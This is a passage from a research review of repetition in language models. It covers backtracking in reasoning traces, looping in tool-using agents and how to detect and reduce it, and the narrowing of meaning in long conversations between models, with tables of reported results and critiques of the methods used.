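| Easy problem | 81 of 90 correct (90%) | 10 of 10 correct (100%) |
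| Hard problem | 2 of 10 correct (20%) | 36 of 90 correct (40%) |
| Both together | 83 of 100 correct (83%) | 46 of 100 correct (46%) |

Traces that often return to earlier ideas do better on each problem, but they do much worse when the problems are pooled, because most of these traces are attempts at the hard problem. A fair comparison must use attempts at the same problem.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions need longer traces, but that among attempts at the same question, shorter ones are more often correct. But when Marjanović and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each of 30 AIME problems 50 times, accuracy on several problems rose with length up to a point and then fell. Accuracy followed the same curve when the model multiplied two numbers of 7 to 11 digits. The model was always right with up to six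 digits and almost always wrong with more than 12, regardless of trace length.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) more directly tests whether returning to earlier ideas helps. The study used 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, on 300 math and 198 science questions. A language model labeled each passage as progress or review, where review includes checking, restating and backtracking. To remove the effect of question difficulty, the researchers subtracted each question's average from the figures for its traces before calculating correlations.

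For most models, traces with a larger share of review were still less accurate, so difficulty alone does not explain the link between returning and error. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more accurate on math when it reviewed more, and so were some DeepSeek models on easier questions. The share of steps in branches that the model abandoned was a better predictor of accuracy. A larger share went with lower accuracy in all ten models, on both sets of questions.

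### Do failed attempts cause later errors?

Comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't show that review causes failure, because an attempt that starts badly both needs more review and is more likely to fail. Feng and colleagues therefore took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, cut each one off just after an abandoned branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the branch removed or replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the correct answer.

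| Model | Abandoned branch | Kept | Summarized | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B | First | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B | Last | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Removing the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points, so failed work that stays in the text can mislead the model even after it has changed direction. The effect is probably smaller for a typical branch, because every trace in the experiment had ended in a wrong answer. Abandoned branches in successful traces may do less harm or even help. An abandoned branch can also consist entirely of new ideas, so it is not the same as repetition. The experiment supports removing failed attempts, but it does not show that returning to a sound earlier result is harmful.

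### When repeated or empty text helps

Text that adds no information can still be useful in a prompt. A second copy of a prompt has no new wording or ideas, and a model could predict it almost perfectly. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested seven models without step-by-step reasoning and found that giving them the whole prompt twice often made their answers more accurate. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly reduced it in none. On a task that asks for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

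This happens because each token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it. When a question follows a long list, the model processes the list before it has the question. In the second copy, the names all come after the question, so the model can use the question when processing them.

When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, repetition improved only five of 28 results and worsened one. They had expected little benefit because models often begin their reasoning by restating the question. The effect also depends on what is repeated. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question, not the passage it was about, and found no effect on accuracy.

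Filler text has less consistent effects, even though any extra token gives the model another round of computation. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help in Leviathan and colleagues' tests, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that the older models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler. But Brauer (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that two newer models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, work out intermediate results while processing dots or counting sequences, and that the benefit remains when the model writes the filler itself.

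The benefit of repeating a question in the prompt is only a limited defense of repetition in traces. In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), accuracy peaked when the prompt contained the question two or three times, then declined with more copies. One explanation given in the paper is that many copies act as examples to imitate, so the model starts repeating the question instead of answering it.

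## Repeated actions in agents and task failure

An agent that repeats itself uses extra tool calls and money as well as extra words. Repetition is also easier to detect in an agent's actions than in a written trace, because every action returns a result that software can check for novelty. Researchers have used these checks to measure how often agents loop and to test whether looping makes them fail.

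### Four definitions of an agent loop

*DeLoop* (Chen et al.) counts a step as a looping action if it repeats an earlier call and gets the same result. Differences in spacing or argument order don't matter, but a result counts as new if even one character changes. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one looping action.

In one example, an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server and gets the coordinates (3, 0). Later it runs the same search twice more and gets the same coordinates, because it had not marked that server as visited. The two later searches are looping actions. The agent eventually marks the server.

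*TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents' failures, uses a stricter definition based on the state of the environment. A cycle is a series of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, or a single action that changes nothing. A cycle counts as a loop only if it immediately follows an identical one. The loop ratio is the number of actions in loops divided by the total number of actions. If an agent takes four actions, opening and closing a drawer twice, the second pair is a loop, so the ratio is 2/4, or 0.5.

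The *Agent Stuck Detector* in OpenHands, a platform for software agents, flags a run when the same action has produced the same result four times or led to an error three times. It also flags two actions that alternate for six cycles. It compares the agent's stated thoughts as well as its calls, so it may miss a repeated call if the thought is reworded. The method in *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts how often an agent has taken the same action in the same observed state and intervenes before the third time.

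The table applies the four rules to three short runs.

| Run | Same call and result (DeLoop) | Repeated cycle (TIDE) | Four identical results (OpenHands) | Third time in the same state (LoopRoute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same search four times and get the same result | Steps 2–4 | Steps 2–4 | Step 4 | Step 3, before it runs |
| Open and close a drawer twice | Steps 3–4 | Steps 3–4 | None | None |
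| Run a test, edit the code, run the test again and get the same failure | Step 3 | None | None | None |

The last run shows a weakness in the DeLoop rule, which ignores what the agent did between two calls. The second test result is identical to the first, but the programmer learns from it that the edit didn't fix the fault.

The figures also have different units. A 30-step run with one looping action counts as one whole run in the loop rate, but that action is only about 3% of the run's steps.

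### Polling, retries and trivial differences

The DeLoop rule treats polling as looping until the answer changes, even when the polling is sensible, such as checking every minute whether a download has finished. This makes the rule risky to use for stopping an agent automatically. A reply in *Loop prevention in Deep Agents with repeated tool calls*, a thread on the software company LangChain's forum, objects that stopping at the first identical result confuses loops with polling and with checks made after a change. The agent software OpenClaw has a separate check for known polling tools.

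A faulty tool can make an agent poll endlessly. In a bug report on Google's AI developer forum, a user describes an agent that kept checking on a command that had already finished, because the tool returned "RUNNING" each time until the user cancelled the run.

Whether a retry after a timeout counts as a looping action depends on its result. If the second attempt succeeds, its result is new and no rule flags it. If it fails with the same message, it counts as a looping action, although a brief outage may justify several attempts. If the error message includes the time, every failure looks new, so an agent could retry forever without any attempt being counted as a looping action.

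A trivial change to the call can also hide repetition. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection*, the documentation for a commercial tool, warns that calls never match if the model adds a new timestamp to each one. Developers can fix this by specifying which arguments to compare.

A looser definition for every tool would count useful calls as repetition. For example, an agent that searches a grid cell by cell has to make calls that differ by one number. Chen and colleagues also counted near-duplicates, such as calls with slightly different arguments, and found them in 76% of runs by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Runs with near-duplicates failed less often than runs without them. The odds ratio for failure, which is the odds of failing with the pattern divided by the odds without it, was 0.68.

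Some loops come from the program's code rather than from the model repeating a mistake. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for paths that could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. In one case, the program kept calling the model as long as the model requested web searches, with no maximum. A limit on the number of calls would stop such a run, but it would not help a stuck agent find something else to try.

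### How strongly loops predict failure

Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into tasks an agent solves through tool calls. In all six models they compared, looping runs failed more often than loop-free ones. Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of looping runs and 68% of loop-free ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model from Google, failed in 48% of looping runs and 12% of loop-free ones.

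For Qwen3-8B, a loop is a weak sign that a run will fail, since most runs without one fail too. The share of failed runs that looped would show this more directly, but Chen and colleagues measured the model's failure rates and its main loop rate on different tasks, so combining them would mix samples. For three Gemini models, both figures come from the same 300 runs, so the counts can be calculated from the published percentages.

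| Model | Looping runs that failed | Loop-free runs that failed | Failed runs that looped | Successful runs that looped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66 of 108 | 70 of 192 | 49% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 81 of 158 | 34 of 142 | 70% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49 of 103 | 23 of 197 | 68% | 24% |

Stopping Gemini 3.1 Pro at its first looping action would have ended 49 runs that failed anyway and 54 that succeeded, so even for this model, a single loop is a poor reason to abandon a run.

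Looping is an even weaker sign of failure for Qwen3-8B when the model has access to its full history. The odds ratio for failure was 1.62, which implies that about 32% of failed runs looped, compared with 22% of successful ones.

Some of the association between looping and failure probably comes from run length. Qwen3-8B's looping runs had 10.5 more actions on average than its loop-free runs, and longer runs have more chances to repeat an action. Looping actions made up 4% of the first five steps but 43% of steps 16 to 20. As with written traces, task difficulty could cause both the looping and the failure.

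Another result supports this explanation. With the full history, repeating a call and getting a *different* result had an odds ratio of 2.00, higher than for exact loops. Those repeats returned new information, so a lack of it cannot explain why the runs failed.

### When the agent's history is shortened

When an agent's history outgrows the amount of text its model can process, the software has to shorten it, and the agent may lose the record of what it has already done. In Chen and colleagues' main setting, the software shortens the history whenever it exceeds 4,096 tokens. It keeps the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and the model replaces the rest with a summary. This limit makes the test severe, since current models accept far longer histories.

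Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and 57.3% with summaries. It looped in 51.0% of runs with a limit of 8,192 tokens and 64.7% with a limit of 2,048. In the main setting, looping actions made up about a quarter of all steps.

The increase was smaller in some other models. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 44% of runs with or without summaries. For the Gemini models, Chen and colleagues first compared full-history runs on all tasks with summarized runs that were long enough to trigger a summary, which made the effect look larger. When both conditions covered the same tasks, summaries raised the loop rate from 33% to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 41% to 47% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

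To test whether seeing the latest call and its result affects repetition, Chen and colleagues took 300 histories from 253 tasks, each ending just before Qwen3-8B's next action. They made a second version of each history with that call and result removed, then sampled the next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples from the full histories and 48.8% from the shortened ones.

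This is strong evidence that the model uses the record to avoid immediate repetition. It does not measure the effect of ordinary summaries, which keep the latest messages and remove older ones. Repeating a call isn't a reasoning error if nothing in the text shows that the call was already made.

The exact wording of the record mattered little. At 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with one sentence stating the action and its result, and 43.3% with neither. A good summary should therefore be able to prevent many loops, but the summaries Chen and colleagues tested did not. The loop rate was 62.7% even when the summary listed the actions the agent had tried.

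Lost records also explain only some of the loops. With ordinary summaries, 25.2% of runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the agent's context, close to the 29.0% of runs that looped when the agent kept the full history. Another 32.1% repeated only calls that the summary had replaced. Summaries therefore seem to add a second kind of loop to one that occurs without them. OpenClaw guards against the second kind by ending a run if the agent repeats a call and gets the same result soon after the software has shortened the history.

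### Does ending loops prevent failures?

If loops cause failures, an agent that stops looping should succeed more often. Chen and colleagues tested this by training models on their own loops. Whenever a model looped and later recovered, they paired the looping action with the first later action that was different and did not loop. They then trained the model to favor the later action using direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. The training did not use correct answers or information about which runs succeeded. The table shows results with summarized histories.

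| Model | Loop rate, before → after | Success, before → after | Steps per task, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

If loops caused the whole difference in failure rates, success should rise by roughly that difference multiplied by the fall in the loop rate. For Qwen3-8B, the expected gain is 0.172 × 51.2, or 8.8 percentage points, but success rose by only 0.8. For Qwen3-14B, looping runs failed 23.1 points more often, so the expected gain is 0.231 × 30.6, or 7.1 points, and success rose by 7.2. The failure rates come from other tasks, so the close match for the larger model may be luck, but the smaller model's shortfall is large enough to be harder to explain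 that way.

Training seems to have taught Qwen3-8B mainly to stop sooner. Chen and colleagues had the trained and untrained versions each choose one action at 250 points where the untrained model had looped. After training, the share of looping actions fell from 15.6% to 6.0%, while the share of final answers rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. The model chose the action that had originally ended the loop about as often as before. On 164 tasks, the trained model answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of those runs in 2.7 steps, while the untrained model solved the same share in 13.0, so the extra steps had been wasted.

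An agent can have a low loop rate because it gives up early. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a higher learning rate, its loop rate fell to 0.7% and its runs shortened to an average of 1.6 steps, but its success rate fell to 19.3%. Shorter runs do not fully explain why the main training reduced looping, because the share of looping actions also fell from 22.3% to 4.1% in steps 6 to 10 of the runs that got that far.

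Success can also improve without a fall in loops. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on pairs from other environments, success on CodeGym rose to 31.3% while the loop rate barely changed, at 55.3%. Raising the untrained model's temperature to 0.7 increased success to 29.3% and the loop rate to 63.3%. Each figure comes from a single run through 300 tasks, so small differences are uncertain, but the results are hard to reconcile with loops being the main obstacle.

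The most direct test used a blocker that refused to run a repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. With the blocker, only 5.7% of runs contained a loop among executed calls, about the same as after training. But Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and its success rate was 25.3%. For this model, repeated calls seem to be mostly a symptom of failure to find a useful next step.

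Reduced looping may have contributed to the larger models' gains. These models solve more tasks to begin with, so they may be better able to use the steps that looping would otherwise take up. The training could also have improved their choices in other ways. A blocker test on the larger models could help separate the two explanations, but Chen and colleagues did not report one.

### Few loops, many failures

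*TIDE* covers a wider range of models and tasks, and its results also show that agents can fail without looping. In BlocksWorld, where an agent rearranges stacks of blocks, Llama-3.1-8B spent only 3.2% of its actions in loops but solved 32% of tasks, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking spent 28.5% in loops and solved 77%. GLM-4-32B had no loops in the household tasks of ALFWorld, yet it solved only 38% of them.

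*TIDE* compares loop ratios with a score that rewards early success, and describes a low loop ratio as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. The BlocksWorld figures suggest that "necessary" is too strong. Contrary to the paper's claim, larger models also did not always loop less. From Qwen3-4B-Instruct to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the loop ratio fell from 15.8% to 1.0% in BlocksWorld but rose from 32.0% to 37.7% in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes.

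In agents that operate a computer screen, one weakness can cause both loops and failures. On a set of desktop tasks, the agent UI-TARS-72B-DPO scored 26.3 on the early-success measure in runs without loops and 5.3 in runs with them. About half of its looping actions were clicks. The paper attributes this to poor aim, because an agent that keeps missing a button will see the same screen and click again. A rule against repeated clicks would stop the loop but not improve the agent's aim.

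A robotics experiment provides more evidence that loops can do harm. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave language models a lockbox, a puzzle with four moving parts in which the position of one part can lock another. The model had 20 moves to free a target part and had to work out which parts locked which others from the results of its moves. In a simulated version, they sometimes gave GPT-4o a false report of what its last move had done.

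Success rose from 23% with accurate reports to roughly 66% when 40% of reports were false, although false reports should make a puzzle harder. It then declined as the errors became more frequent. Trials with loops followed the opposite pattern. They were most common with accurate reports, at about 80%, and about 26% less common when success peaked. Across groups of trials, the correlation between looping and success was −0.69.

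Zenkri and Brock suggest that false reports interrupted loops and so led the model to try other moves. The experiment shows that changing the reports affected success, but it cannot establish that fewer loops were the reason. False reports might also have helped by making the model explore more even when it wasn't looping. In addition, their definition of a loop counts any recurring sequence of three or more moves, and a trial that succeeds early has fewer moves in which one could occur. The 210 trials used one older model and one puzzle, so the effect may differ in size for current agents.

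### Falling entropy as an early warning

A repeated action is visible only after the agent has proposed it, so some researchers look for earlier signs in action entropy. This is the model's uncertainty about its next action, calculated from token probabilities. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues found that action entropy starts to fall tens to hundreds of turns before an agent begins to loop. Their detector uses a statistical test to check whether recent entropy values tend to be lower than those from normal runs.

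*TIDE* also finds lower entropy during loops and attributes it to overconfidence. But low entropy within a loop is weak evidence of overconfidence, since copying lowers entropy anyway. The earlier decline is more informative because it begins before the repetition. Entropy might also fall when an agent has understood a task and is carrying out routine steps, so a useful alarm has to distinguish this from a decline that leads to a loop.

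Duan, Shieh and colleagues tried to reduce looping by either raising the temperature or summarizing the history. Raising the temperature cut the loop rate from 13.7% to 8.2% in the coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and from 26.7% to 22.9% in a smaller model. Summarizing the history cut it to 9.6% and 24.5%, respectively.

Raising the temperature and summarizing the history both increased loops in Chen and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B. Timing may be one reason, because Chen and colleagues raised the temperature for whole runs and summarized whenever the history became too long, even if the agent was making progress. A summary written when an agent is close to looping may remove repetitive text that would lead to more repetition, while a routine summary is more likely to remove a useful record. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

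### Calling a stronger model

When an agent gets stuck in a loop, getting help can be better than stopping the run. Yu and colleagues developed LoopRoute for agents controlled by a decision model, which scores a list of permitted actions and picks one without writing reasoning. Their main example is Jev, which is fast and cheap but often gets stuck. When Jev proposes the same action in the same observed state for a third time, LoopRoute discards the proposal and lets a language model choose up to two actions before Jev takes over again.

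In one ALFWorld task, for example, Jev had to cool a tomato and put it in a microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. The language model opened the door and took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task six steps later. Without help, Jev was still repeating itself at the 100-step limit.

Yu and colleagues tested LoopRoute on ALFWorld, the MapReader navigation task, and a cooking game. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, and its last two rows are averages over seven language models.

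| Method | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6 | 39.0 | 54.0 |
| Jev's next-best action in place of a repeat | 88.8 | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| Language model takes over after repeats | 98.6 | 99.1 | 84.1 |
| Language model throughout | 98.8 | 99.7 | 94.3 |

LoopRoute came close to the language models' own results on the first two benchmarks and cut the average cost by 71% on ALFWorld and 31% on MapReader.

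The second row shows that blocking can help when the software replaces the repeated action with a different one, whereas Chen and colleagues' blocker left Qwen3-8B to find an alternative itself. But preventing repetition accounted for only part of the gain. On MapReader, Jev alone took 5,462 actions that it had already taken at least twice in the same state. Using the next-best action reduced this to 42, while LoopRoute with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reduced it only to 282. Yet LoopRoute solved 97% of the tasks, compared with 62% for the next-best rule, because its language model could choose a useful next step.

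The timing of the language-model calls also mattered. Yu and colleagues compared LoopRoute with a version that called the language model at random. With almost the same number of language-model actions per task, LoopRoute solved 99% of MapReader tasks and the random version solved 74%. The random version returned control after every action, so part of LoopRoute's advantage may come from letting the language model take two actions in a row.

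Loops predicted failure much better for Jev than for the Gemini models. All 30 of Jev's failed ALFWorld runs contained a third repeat, compared with 14 of the 104 successful ones. On MapReader, all 61 failed runs contained one, compared with 3 of the 39 successful ones. The difference between Jev and the Gemini models is partly because the rule used for Jev is stricter than DeLoop's and takes the state into account. Almost all of Jev's failures also lasted the full 100 steps, which left plenty of time for repetition. When Yu and colleagues also called the language model whenever Jev's confidence was low, requests on ALFWorld rose by 74%, but the number of solved tasks stayed at 127 of 134.

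OpenRouter's software has a similar option that gives a stuck agent one turn with a stronger model and then switches back. However, help that comes only after a loop begins can be too late. GPT-6-Astra solved all 100 cooking games when it controlled every step, but only 83 when it took over after repeated actions. In each of the 17 failures, Jev had taken an irreversible action that lost the game.

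## Long runs without outside input

An agent with tools receives outside input after every action, even if only an error message. In a closed run, a model reads only earlier text from itself and other models in the same conversation, so any new ideas must come from the models. Researchers have continued such runs for hundreds of rounds to see whether new ideas stop appearing. The range of ideas usually narrowed, but the amount of narrowing depended heavily on how researchers measured it.

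### Conversations between two models

In 2025 Anthropic reported that copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, kept drifting to the same theme. Ko and Geiping (2026) recount in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that over 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols, with an extremely small vocabulary. Anthropic called this endpoint a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. One proposed explanation is that each copy responded to the other's positive tone with a slightly more positive one, and this built up over many turns.

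Different models can converge too. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two older base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, and gave them no instructions. Each model received only the other's latest output and continued it with up to 50 tokens, for 25 turns. The researchers started 50 conversations from different sentences, including the openings of novels and news articles, and judged that 35 fell into repetition. One began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops and ended by repeating "I like to go to the local grocery store" with little changed but the place: the pharmacy, the post office, the library and so on.

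This setup made loops likely, because neither model had access to anything older than the last reply. Maiti and colleagues also built an automatic detector that flags a conversation when consecutive outputs stay very similar for three steps. They chose its cutoffs to match their own labels, so it does not independently confirm the count of 35.

Ko and Geiping studied newer models in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies started out close to those of other models in embedding space, then moved toward a region typical of that model. When two different models debated, they did not influence each other equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew other models toward its own style, which included commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

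Ko and Geiping's main score for the separation between these regions is weaker evidence than it appears. The score is the average squared distance between two models' final replies, divided by the spread of one model's own replies, and they interpret values above 1 as separation. But the average squared distance between two groups equals the squared distance between their centers plus the spread of both groups, so the score is always above 1. Two groups with the same center and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight published scores are below 2. The debates they repeated with three random seeds are better evidence, because they ended in similar regions each time.

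### Three copies and no topic

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran much longer conversations, in which three copies of one model talked to one another for 1,000 rounds, speaking in random order. The prompt placed them in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and let them take any action, but gave them no topic, role or goal. Each copy could read recent messages, plus passages that the software retrieved from earlier rounds. The researchers completed 15 runs, three with each of five models (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra).

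They were looking for semantic collapse, in which the range of meanings in a run narrows while its vocabulary keeps growing. They divided each run into intervals of ten rounds and computed one embedding, e_t, for all the text in interval t. They then used four measures:

- Within-run distance, which compares an interval with the first one: 1 − cos(e_t, e_1).
- Step-to-step distance, which compares an interval with the one before it: 1 − cos(e_t, e_(t−1)).
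- Cross-run distance, which compares the same interval in separate runs of one model and averages over the pairs.
- The Vendi Score, the effective number of different passages, divided here by the number of passages.

No single distance is enough to show whether a run keeps adding information. If a run changes subject in its second interval and then repeats itself, its within-run distance stays high, but its step-to-step distance drops to zero. A run that keeps alternating between two subjects has a high step-to-step distance even though nothing new appears.

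The runs kept introducing new words, but the rate fell from 4.7 per 100 words in the first 200 rounds to 0.7 per 100 in the last 200. The later rate was still twice what random draws from the same word frequencies would produce.

Meaning changed much less. Within-run distance rose at first, then leveled off, averaging 0.192 over the last 500 rounds, where 0 would mean no change from the start. The upward trend in the second half was about 0.001 per 100 rounds, too small to distinguish from zero.

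When a run's distance from its start rises and then levels off, the run has stopped moving away, but its range of meanings hasn't necessarily shrunk. Two other results are evidence that it did. Kong and colleagues drew sets of ten 16-token passages from the first and last thirds of each run, and the Vendi Score fell slightly, from the equivalent of 7.2 different passages to 7.0. They also used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and needs no embeddings. The effective number of topics per interval fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

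The five models' outputs remained distinct. A classifier trained on shorter runs correctly identified which model wrote the text in 93% of the first 200 rounds and 99% of the last 200. This fits Ko and Geiping's finding that each model tends toward its own region.

### The comparison with Reddit

It is hard to judge whether 0.192 is low without knowing how far human conversations move. Kong and colleagues gave six questions from Reddit's AskReddit forum to groups of three copies of the same model, testing four models in all. They compared 20,000 tokens of each model conversation with 20,000 tokens of the human comments on the same question.

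| Measure | Reddit | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the first 200 tokens | 0.507 | 0.367 |
| Effective number of different passages, out of 20 | 11.2 | 5.0 |

The human discussions moved further from their start on all six questions. Their Vendi Score also rose slightly over time, while the models' fell slightly.

The number of participants may account for some of the gap. An AskReddit thread collects answers from many strangers, who may not have read one another's comments, while each model conversation had three participants with identical training. When Kong and colleagues adjusted for the number of contributors, the gap in distance fell only slightly, from 0.140 to 0.126, but the gap in the normalized Vendi Score fell from 0.313 to 0.225. This adjustment is uncertain because there were only six threads, none of them limited to three people. A closer comparison would use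 conversations of the same length among three people.

### A larger vocabulary with less variety in meaning

Kong and colleagues then tested 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 produced the most striking result. Phi-4's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but its within-run distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02 and its cross-run distance from 0.45 to 0.02. GPT-4-mini's vocabulary grew 21-fold, but its within-run distance fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

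At a temperature of 2, the models wrote unrelated word fragments, bits of code and scraps of several languages. This text scores as extremely varied on a vocabulary count, but its embedding barely changes from interval to interval because long stretches of random fragments resemble each other.

Within-run distance was generally highest at intermediate temperatures, so more randomness does not always narrow the range of meaning. Separate runs differed even at temperature zero, perhaps because each run gave the copies different names and small differences early in a conversation can grow.

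### Why none of the interventions counts as a success

Besides temperature, the simpler changes were longer replies, a decoding method that avoids recent content, removing long-term memory, retrieving more varied memories, and new prompts and personas. The deeper ones were mixed groups of models, models with fewer safety restrictions, suppression of the tendency to agree, reinforcement learning for diversity, larger and smaller groups, other simulation software, and unrelated text inserted at intervals.

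Reinforcement learning produced the largest measured gains, but the model had learned to write nonsense. Kong and colleagues rewarded Qwen-7B for replies that differed from the last two rounds, the opening rounds and the other copies' replies. Cross-run distance rose by 0.26 and within-run distance by 0.40, both statistically significant. One run repeated variations on "next step" in several languages, and the others settled on different fragments, so the runs were far apart even though each was repetitive. When the researchers measured distance from the second interval instead of the first, the within-run gain shrank to 0.09 and was no longer significant, because the text had moved away from its opening once and then changed little.

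The failure of the other 12 is less conclusive, because most conditions had only three runs per model, enough to detect only large, consistent effects. With AutoGen, a different software framework, Phi-4's within-run distance rose by 0.20, about as much as the total distance in the main experiment, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.06). The same framework made no difference to GPT-4-mini. Explicitly telling GPT-4-mini to avoid earlier topics raised its distance by 0.09, which was also not significant.

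Two of the tests helped narrow down the cause. A single copy reading only its own text showed the same early rise and slowdown, so the pattern does not require conversation. Reducing one model's measured bias toward agreement by 58% did not remove the pattern. Kong and colleagues suggest that the cause is a feedback effect in which each passage makes similar passages more likely later. This resembles the explanation for verbatim loops, but applies to meaning rather than exact wording.

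### What the averages hide

The prompt gave the models no reason to move away from where they started. People told only that they could do anything might also settle into a routine. When there is a task, staying close to the start can be desirable. One alternative prompt set up a research brainstorming session with an explorer, a critic and a third member who kept neglected ideas under discussion. It lowered within-run distance by about 0.11 in GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4. This could mean that the models had fewer ideas, or only that they stayed on the topic of research.

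Averaging makes the distances smaller. Suppose any two messages in a run have a cosine similarity of 0.4, whether or not they come from the same interval. Single messages are 0.6 apart, but the averages of two sets of 30 messages have a similarity of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6/30), or 0.95, so they are 0.05 apart. Kong and colleagues embedded long stretches of text and averaged the results, which blends content in a similar way. When they compared single messages instead, the 92nd message in a model conversation was 0.46 from the first, compared with 0.75 on Reddit. The figure of 0.192 therefore does not mean that late messages nearly repeat early ones. The gap between people and models remains whether single messages or averages are compared.

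A run could also keep finding new subjects while its distance from its opening stayed flat, because two late passages can each be 0.2 from the opening and up to 0.72 from each other if they moved away in opposite directions. The topic model results suggest that this did not happen, since the difference between the topics of neighboring intervals fell from 0.165 early in the runs to 0.103 late in them.

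To check the embeddings, Kong and colleagues also asked two language models to rate how similar in meaning 200 pairs of intervals were, without showing them the distances. The ratings fell as distance rose, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. These results support using the distances to rank passages, but they do not show how much new content a distance of 0.192 represents.

### Writing new subjects into a run

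To test whether new material would keep closed runs from narrowing, Kong and colleagues used software that added unrelated passages to the prompts of GPT-4-mini copies every 30 rounds. The conversations moved away briefly and then returned. Outside these shifts, within-run distance averaged 0.203.

Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, used a more forceful method and found a clearer effect. A base model continued a single opening sentence for 4,500 tokens, with the end marker blocked so it could not stop. At regular intervals, the software inserted the start of a new subject, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name", as if the model had written it. Claude Opus 5 then rated short passages of the model's own text for surprise on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows averages over ten opening sentences.

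| Condition | Surprise |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.45 |
| Repetition penalty only | 1.60 |
| Penalty and a paragraph break every 300 tokens | 1.47 |
| Penalty and a passage from earlier in the run every 150 tokens | 1.51 |
| Penalty and a new subject every 150 tokens | 3.02 |
| Penalty and a new subject every 300 tokens | 2.90 |
| Same, with all earlier text except the opening removed | 3.75 |

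The benefit came from the new subject, since neither a break alone nor feeding the run its own text had any effect. Repeating the experiment with ten new openings confirmed the gain.

Some of the improvement came from copying. The software interrupted the model with four sentences in rotation, and when one recurred, the model often repeated what it had written after it the previous time. With interruptions every 150 to 300 tokens, 65% to 80% of the passages that followed were mostly copies. The judge saw only the previous 600 tokens, so it often rated an old passage as new, just as gzip misses repeats outside its window. The judge also rated how well each passage connected with earlier text. When Ono Filho excluded the copies, the gain from introducing a new subject every 150 tokens fell only from 1.42 to 1.19 for surprise, but from 2.37 to 0.71 for connection.

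The improvement also appeared only in short passages. When the judge read each run as a whole, no condition averaged more than 2.5 out of 10 on any measure. Runs with a new subject every 150 tokens read like a series of restarts, so they scored 0.10 for surprise, compared with 1.40 for runs with only the repetition penalty.

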